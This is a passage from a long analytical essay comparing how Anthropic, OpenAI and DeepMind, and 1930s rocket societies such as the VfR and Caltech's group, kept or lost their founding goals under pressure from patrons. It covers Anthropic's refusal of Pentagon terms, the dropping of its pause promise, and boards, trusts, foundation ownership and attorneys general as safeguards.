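As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's leaders decided on their own to refuse. Amodei announced the refusal, and nothing public suggests that the trust forced or even strengthened it. The trust did not gain a board majority until seven weeks later, when it appointed Narasimhan. If Amodei had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms, no safeguard in Anthropic's published structure would clearly have stopped him.

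Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other income. Its sales were then running at about $14 billion a year, so the whole $200 million was less than 1.5 per cent of a year's revenue. Malina's group at Caltech, by contrast, had been nearly destitute when the Air Corps offered it $10,000 in 1939. Refusing also had some commercial benefits. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and Anthropic kept the goodwill of researchers who might have left. Amodei could not have counted on these gains, and the threatened losses were much larger, so the gains do not show that he acted for publicity.

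The courts protected Anthropic from part of the punishment, but Anthropic had to refuse before it knew whether they would. The final ruling came six months after Trump's order, and a smaller company that depended on government work might not have lasted that long.

Anthropic kept its limits but could not impose them on the Pentagon, which had another supplier within hours. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a LessWrong post that may be partly satirical, argues that the company set limits instead of refusing all military work because a full refusal would have handed the classified networks to Musk's Grok. Anthropic lost its place on those networks anyway, but its refusal made the contract terms a public issue. OpenAI added a restriction on domestic surveillance within days, after criticism that would probably have been milder without Anthropic's example.

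### The promise to pause

On the day that Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic removed another promise, this one in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter tests. If a model was about to reach a level that Anthropic was not ready for, the company had promised to pause training or delay release until it was ready.

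The 2023 text did not make this promise conditional on what competitors did. Its main exception covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Any change to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay by a critic, traces how the policy loosened. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, which independently grades labs on risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak", and lowered it again to 1.7 a year later. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. It introduced regular Risk Reports, outside review in certain cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap whose goals Anthropic describes as ambitious but nonbinding.

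| | Policy of 2023 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would stop | When its safety measures fell behind its models | Mainly when it also believed it was well ahead of competitors |
| Effect of a close race | None, short of an extreme emergency | The promise to delay falls away |
| What the public gets | A fixed rule and notice of changes | Risk Reports, published goals and some outside review |

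Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The LessWrong post argues more bluntly that Anthropic had hoped other labs would make similar promises, and that when they did not, the policy became a handicap for one company. On this argument, a lab that pauses alone gets overtaken by labs that care less about safety.

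This reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. The promise to pause was valuable because it would apply even when stopping put Anthropic at a disadvantage. The new version promises a delay mainly when Anthropic has a comfortable lead and a delay would hurt it least. OpenAI's Charter also has a promise to give way, which OpenAI has never acted on or formally withdrawn. Anthropic was more open, since it rewrote its text and explained why, but it still dropped the unconditional promise.

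*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says that every step "happened at a higher valuation", and that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month it published version 3.0. This is weak evidence that investors caused the change, because the company's value was rising so steadily that any change would have coincided with an increase. A better reason for suspicion is that a firm promise to stop would have been awkward for a company about to sign hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts, so no investor would have had to ask for its removal.

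Anthropic had similarly changed its position on whose money it would take. In 2024 it reportedly ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states. He disliked enriching dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's state investment fund joined the next funding round that September.

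The trust did not prevent the removal of the pause. Under the policy, the trust had only a right to be consulted, and it did not object publicly. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic was telling investors by October 2026 that it would not slow the development of the most advanced AI unless the rest of the industry did too. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its competitors if it does not succeed.

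## Which safeguards held under pressure

Most of the rocket groups and all three AI labs had a safeguard that might have kept them to their founding goals. Often the safeguard stayed in place while the people or the money went elsewhere, so the table shows what happened to the work as well as to the safeguard.

| Case | Main safeguard | When it was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Society for Space Travel (VfR) | Statutes naming large spacecraft | 1932, when the Army offered secret work | The statutes stayed the same, and von Braun joined the Army |
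| Society for Progress in Traffic Technics (EVFV) | Refusal of secret money | 1934 | The society kept publishing until 1937, and the Army built its missile anyway |
| GIRD and its successor institute | One powerful protector | 1937, when the secret police arrested him | Police arrested its leaders, and liquid-fuel work shrank |
| Caltech group, later JPL | A university contract, then a new patron | 1949 and 1958 | JPL agreed to build a weapon, then returned to exploration under NASA |
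| American Rocket Society | No dominant patron | After 1945, as members took weapons jobs | It stayed independent but neglected spaceflight for about a decade |
| British Interplanetary Society | Cheap work that it could publish | 1936, when the government forbade its rocket | It kept its purpose and built no rockets |
| DeepMind | Conditions in the sale contract | 2021 to 2026 | Google refused it independence and sold AI to the military |
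| OpenAI | A nonprofit board, later two attorneys general | 2023 and 2025 | The board lost within five days, but the attorneys general preserved nonprofit control |
| Anthropic | Contract limits, backed by other income | February 2026 | The limits held, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |

Three factors explain most of these results: whether anyone could enforce the safeguard against the patron, whether the patron could hire the people it needed and leave the institution behind, and whether the group could survive refusing the patron.

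### Written purposes

A written purpose lets people object when a group departs from it, but someone must have the power to act on the objection. Nobody could have used the VfR's statutes to stop von Braun from taking a job. Precise wording does not provide that power. Anthropic's promise to pause was about as precise as such promises get, and Google's principles named weapons, but each company could rewrite its own text.

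Terms last longer when another party has to agree to change them. OpenAI cannot drop its commitments to California on its own, as Google did with its rule on weapons. DeepMind's sale conditions also involved a second party, but that party was its new owner, and the conditions were not public.

People who believe in a purpose can also take it with them when they leave. According to Time, Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter while he was vice president for research there. He later co-founded Anthropic with a similar aim, and the Charter stayed at OpenAI.

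The public benefit corporation is supposed to give a written purpose legal weight, but courts have rarely had to decide how much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, found very little litigation against directors over a company's purpose. On 29 July 2026, Delaware's business court issued what Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, call the first written decision on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors when control of the company changes hands.

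MPower Financing, a student lender, was running short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders offered financing that would raise their combined stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. A committee of independent directors hired advisers, checked the market for better offers, and accepted the financing. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the market check had been inadequate.

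The court dismissed the case. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the highest price reasonably available, but the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because they must also weigh the company's public purpose and the people it affects. The law also protected this committee because its members had informed themselves and had no personal interest in the deal.

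Directors of an AI lab could rely on this ruling either to turn down a rich buyer or to hand control to one. The MPower stockholders argued only about money, not about how the committee had weighed the public purpose. Lenders could therefore gain control of a public benefit corporation without the court having to decide whether its purpose had suffered.

Reporting rules do not help much either. The Delaware Code's *Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023) requires a public benefit corporation to describe its progress on the public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. OpenAI must report to the public every year because of an agreement with the attorneys general.

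### Boards and trusts

OpenAI's directors had the clearest legal power of any safeguard in the table, but they still lost. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes this to "superstakeholders," employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company cannot replace. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist ordinary shareholders, who can vote and sue, but OpenAI also depended on staff who could leave and on Microsoft, which ran its computers. Earlier in 2023, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its access to the servers.

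Neither the VfR's board nor OpenAI's could offer people enough to make them stay. The VfR's amateurs wanted wages and a laboratory, and OpenAI's employees wanted to protect their valuable shares.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, make a different criticism, that a board with such powers may use them too boldly. They know of only one earlier company whose self-appointed guardians could override investors for a mission that clearly conflicted with profit, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors protect the brand's "social mission" but kept control of operations and finances.

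The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and see the same pattern in the failed dismissal of Altman, after which several safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

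Ben & Jerry's, like DeepMind, negotiated a safeguard as part of its sale. Its directors had a published role and could sue Unilever, which is far more than DeepMind's ethics board is known to have had. Unilever still got around them because it controlled the business.

But two failures are too few to show that strong guardians usually backfire. Fried and Reiter also count harm to investors as part of the failure, but that harm matters less if the question is whether a group kept its founding goal. During the twenty years of quiet disagreement, the directors may have won victories that outsiders never heard about. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes, so he is not a complete outsider.

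Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic was safer for investors because a large enough majority of stockholders could remove the trustees' power. They wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus came out, and the prospectus appears to give the founders and employees the decisive say. That arrangement is a weak point if the superstakeholder theory is right.

### Companies controlled by foundations

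Nonprofit control has a much longer record in northern Europe, especially Denmark, where foundations control large companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies changed managers less often and relied less on debt. About 30 per cent of them survived beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

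Part of this gap exists because founders usually give a foundation a company that is already doing well. When compared only with family firms, foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely to close or be sold. Their ownership was still more stable, and a foundation has no heirs who might want to sell. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, also finds the model financially sustainable. But it warns that the model needs a climate of good governance that "cannot be taken for granted".

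These studies mostly measure whether the company lasts and makes money. Those measures suit the type of foundation Thomsen and colleagues define, whose most important goal is to preserve a business. But the OpenAI Foundation may have to stop its company from releasing a profitable product, and a study of brewers and drug makers cannot show how well it would do that.

Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* separates two reasons for a nonprofit to control a company. The nonprofit may want the company's profits to pay for charitable work, or it may want the company itself to behave in a certain way. Novo Nordisk is mainly an example of the first. According to Fried and Reiter, its foundation's first objective is to give the company a stable basis, and the other three are to support medical research, hospitals and similar causes with money from the company.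 The trustees who control the American chocolate maker Hershey have a duty to keep a school funded. At both companies the charity does well when the business does, so people rarely have to choose between them.

Scholars disagree about how much purpose matters in companies controlled by foundations. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that a shared purpose can partly replace shareholders' control, which helps explain why nonprofit enterprises succeed. Eldar and Ørberg object that companies such as Ikea and Rolex pursue profit much as their competitors do. Their objection is more helpful for the labs, because a foundation can keep control for a century without protecting a founding goal that costs money.

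They also think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring moved it towards the profit-funding model. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, described the restructuring similarly, writing that "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company", the more its nonprofit's stake will be worth (quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy). A foundation run on that basis might give away enormous sums but very rarely stop a release.

Separation between a foundation's board and the company's managers may help. Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies perform better economically when there is more distance between the two. This is weak evidence about safety, but a board that sees the business from outside is also better able to question it. OpenAI has little such distance because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on its board, but they serve one-year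 terms, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues are too short for them to feel much like owners.

### Refusing money, and having several patrons

A group that refuses a patron's money can avoid taking part in the work, but the patron can usually find somebody else to do it. The German society that turned down secret funds in 1934 did not delay the missile, and OpenAI replaced Anthropic on the Pentagon's networks. Fried and Reiter expect that if one or two AI companies hold back for the sake of a mission, competitors will take the business they give up.

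Whether a group can survive refusing a patron depends on how much it costs to run and who else will fund it. The EVFV had only a magazine to print, and Anthropic had other customers, but the work of Malina's group in 1939 was expensive and the group had no other income.

Malina's sounding rocket reached other scientists because the Navy was willing to pay for it, and Anthropic's commercial customers did not need the company to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons. These cases suggest that a group should look for several patrons, but having several helps only if they want different things.

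OpenAI's investors are less useful as a safeguard because they all expect a return. Eldar and Ørberg argue that a nonprofit's mission is most at risk when outside investors have influence over its company, even if the nonprofit holds the votes. Anthropic has the same problem with its suppliers of chips and computing, which compete with one another but all benefit when Anthropic buys more.

### Publication and protest

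Freedom to publish is one of the easiest safeguards to lose, because a patron can ask for secrecy without asking researchers to change their goals. The rocket societies needed publicity to attract members and money, so secrecy threatened their survival. An AI lab, by contrast, can sell access to a model without explaining how it works, and secrecy may protect its income.

Some secrecy may serve the labs' founding goals, since a published method could help somebody misuse a powerful system. A drop in publication is therefore a weaker sign of a takeover for the labs than it was for the rocket groups. The German regime allowed articles about space travel but kept the rocket engines secret, so the topics a group may publish on matter as much as the amount it publishes. Outsiders who want to know what a military contract allows will learn little from essays on AI's benefits.

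Outsiders have learned about such contracts mostly through leaks and a lawsuit. These disclosures did not stop the deals, but they let other people object. The British Interplanetary Society is the clearest case of publication preserving a founding purpose, mainly because publishing was most of what it did.

Staff have real power when their employer cannot easily replace them, but they do not always use it to defend the founding goal. Google's employees stopped one military contract in 2018 but could not stop another in 2026, and OpenAI's employees defeated the board whose job was to put the mission first. Employees with valuable shares have a personal reason to prefer growth, although the resignations at Google show that this does not decide everyone's view.

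Leaving a group rarely changed what it did, as Malina's and Ley's departures showed. Former staff can do more if they take what they know to someone with legal authority. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) reports that twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief arguing that ending nonprofit control would "fundamentally violate its mission". The restructuring that followed left the nonprofit in control, though the attorneys general also had other evidence and other critics to consider.

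### Outside enforcers and new patrons

The attorneys general of Delaware and California achieved more at OpenAI than its own board had. They did not work for the company or own its shares, and it could not replace them. They could act because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic and DeepMind, had started as a charity.

An attorney general may still protect a charity's money more successfully than its purpose. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the campaign group Public Citizen cited the 1990s conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross of California as a precedent against OpenAI. That conversion required more than $3.2 billion in charitable payments. Such a payment makes sense when money can replace what the public loses, but it cannot replace the OpenAI Foundation's power to stop an unsafe model.

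The agreement with OpenAI also depends on future officials. Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general will always have "the will, the means or the political clout" to enforce it. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement should its structure hinder a stock market listing. OpenAI has made no such request in public. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA, in an abstract reprinted on LexBlog, argues that the 2025 structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". In his view, Delaware designed its law for businesses that add a public purpose, but OpenAI used it to let a charity's company pursue profit.

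Tax law also has a gap. Eldar and Ørberg point out that American law strictly limits how much of a business a private foundation may own, but leaves most other charities free to control companies with outside investors. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation still counts as a public charity, which exempts it from those limits. Eldar and Ørberg would instead require a nonprofit's board to be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the company it controls. OpenAI's board would find that requirement hard to meet because some directors have stakes in OpenAI's suppliers.

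Outside enforcement works only if the state is willing to restrain the patron. The VfR's leaders went to court in Hitler's Germany without success, while Anthropic sued its own government and won a ruling within six months.

Changing patrons did the most to restore a founding goal, but JPL could not have changed patrons without Sputnik. Cleaver's proposed Interplanetary Authority would also have been a patron that wanted exploration, but no government created it. An AI lab would need a public body to replace its investors, one willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing and to put safety ahead of speed. No government is known to have offered this to any of the three labs.

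### Where the comparison breaks

Legal scholars more often compare the labs with other companies. Fried and Reiter treat Ben & Jerry's as the only real precedent for guardians who can override investors, and Eldar and Ørberg draw on Ikea, Rolex and Patagonia. Those companies are legally more similar to the labs than the rocket groups are, but the rocket groups better show how a patron can redirect a technology that its inventors cannot afford to develop. The comparison with the rocket groups still has several weak points.

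Some rocket engineers faced prison or death, and no charter or trust could have protected anyone once the Gestapo was closing amateur groups and the Soviet secret police were shooting engineers. An AI researcher who objects may lose a job or a fortune but can usually find other work. The two groups' risks are closer at the moment of takeover, though. Von Braun accepted the Army's terms while Germany was still a republic, and JPL was in a democracy when it agreed to turn the Corporal into a weapon. The American government also threatened to compel Anthropic under a Cold War law, so democratic patrons can use legal force as well as money.

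A large company may be better able to refuse a customer than to slow down. Anthropic could afford lawyers and a lost contract, whereas the unemployed craftsmen at the Raketenflugplatz had almost no bargaining power. But a lab that stopped developing new models would still owe its suppliers for the computers, while a small club could stop its experiments without ruining anyone.

In the 1930s, armies were almost the only buyers for large rockets. The AI labs sell to businesses, governments and the general public, so they are freer to turn one customer away, and the Pentagon therefore had less power over Anthropic than the German Army had over the VfR. The companies that supply computing are fewer and harder to replace than the labs' customers. They may be closer to the Army's role, although they have not told the labs what to build.

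The most important difference is in the goals. The rocket enthusiasts wanted to reach space, and a missile engine could also help somebody get there. They could build weapons for years and still see spaceflight as the next step. The labs have a similar goal, to build very capable AI, and their patrons' money clearly helps with that. But their founding texts also say they should build it carefully and for everyone's benefit. A lab cannot postpone this the way the enthusiasts could postpone spaceflight, because it applies to each system the lab trains and releases, and careful work on a later model would not undo the harm from an earlier, careless one.

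Success is also harder to recognise in AI than in rocketry. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear that Sputnik was in orbit, but there is no agreed way to check whether an AI company is benefiting humanity. Eldar and Ørberg suggest that independent bodies could certify some companies' social missions, for example by checking whether they employ disadvantaged workers. They concede that this may be impractical when the mission is the responsible use of AI, and would instead rely on supervision by government and tax agencies.
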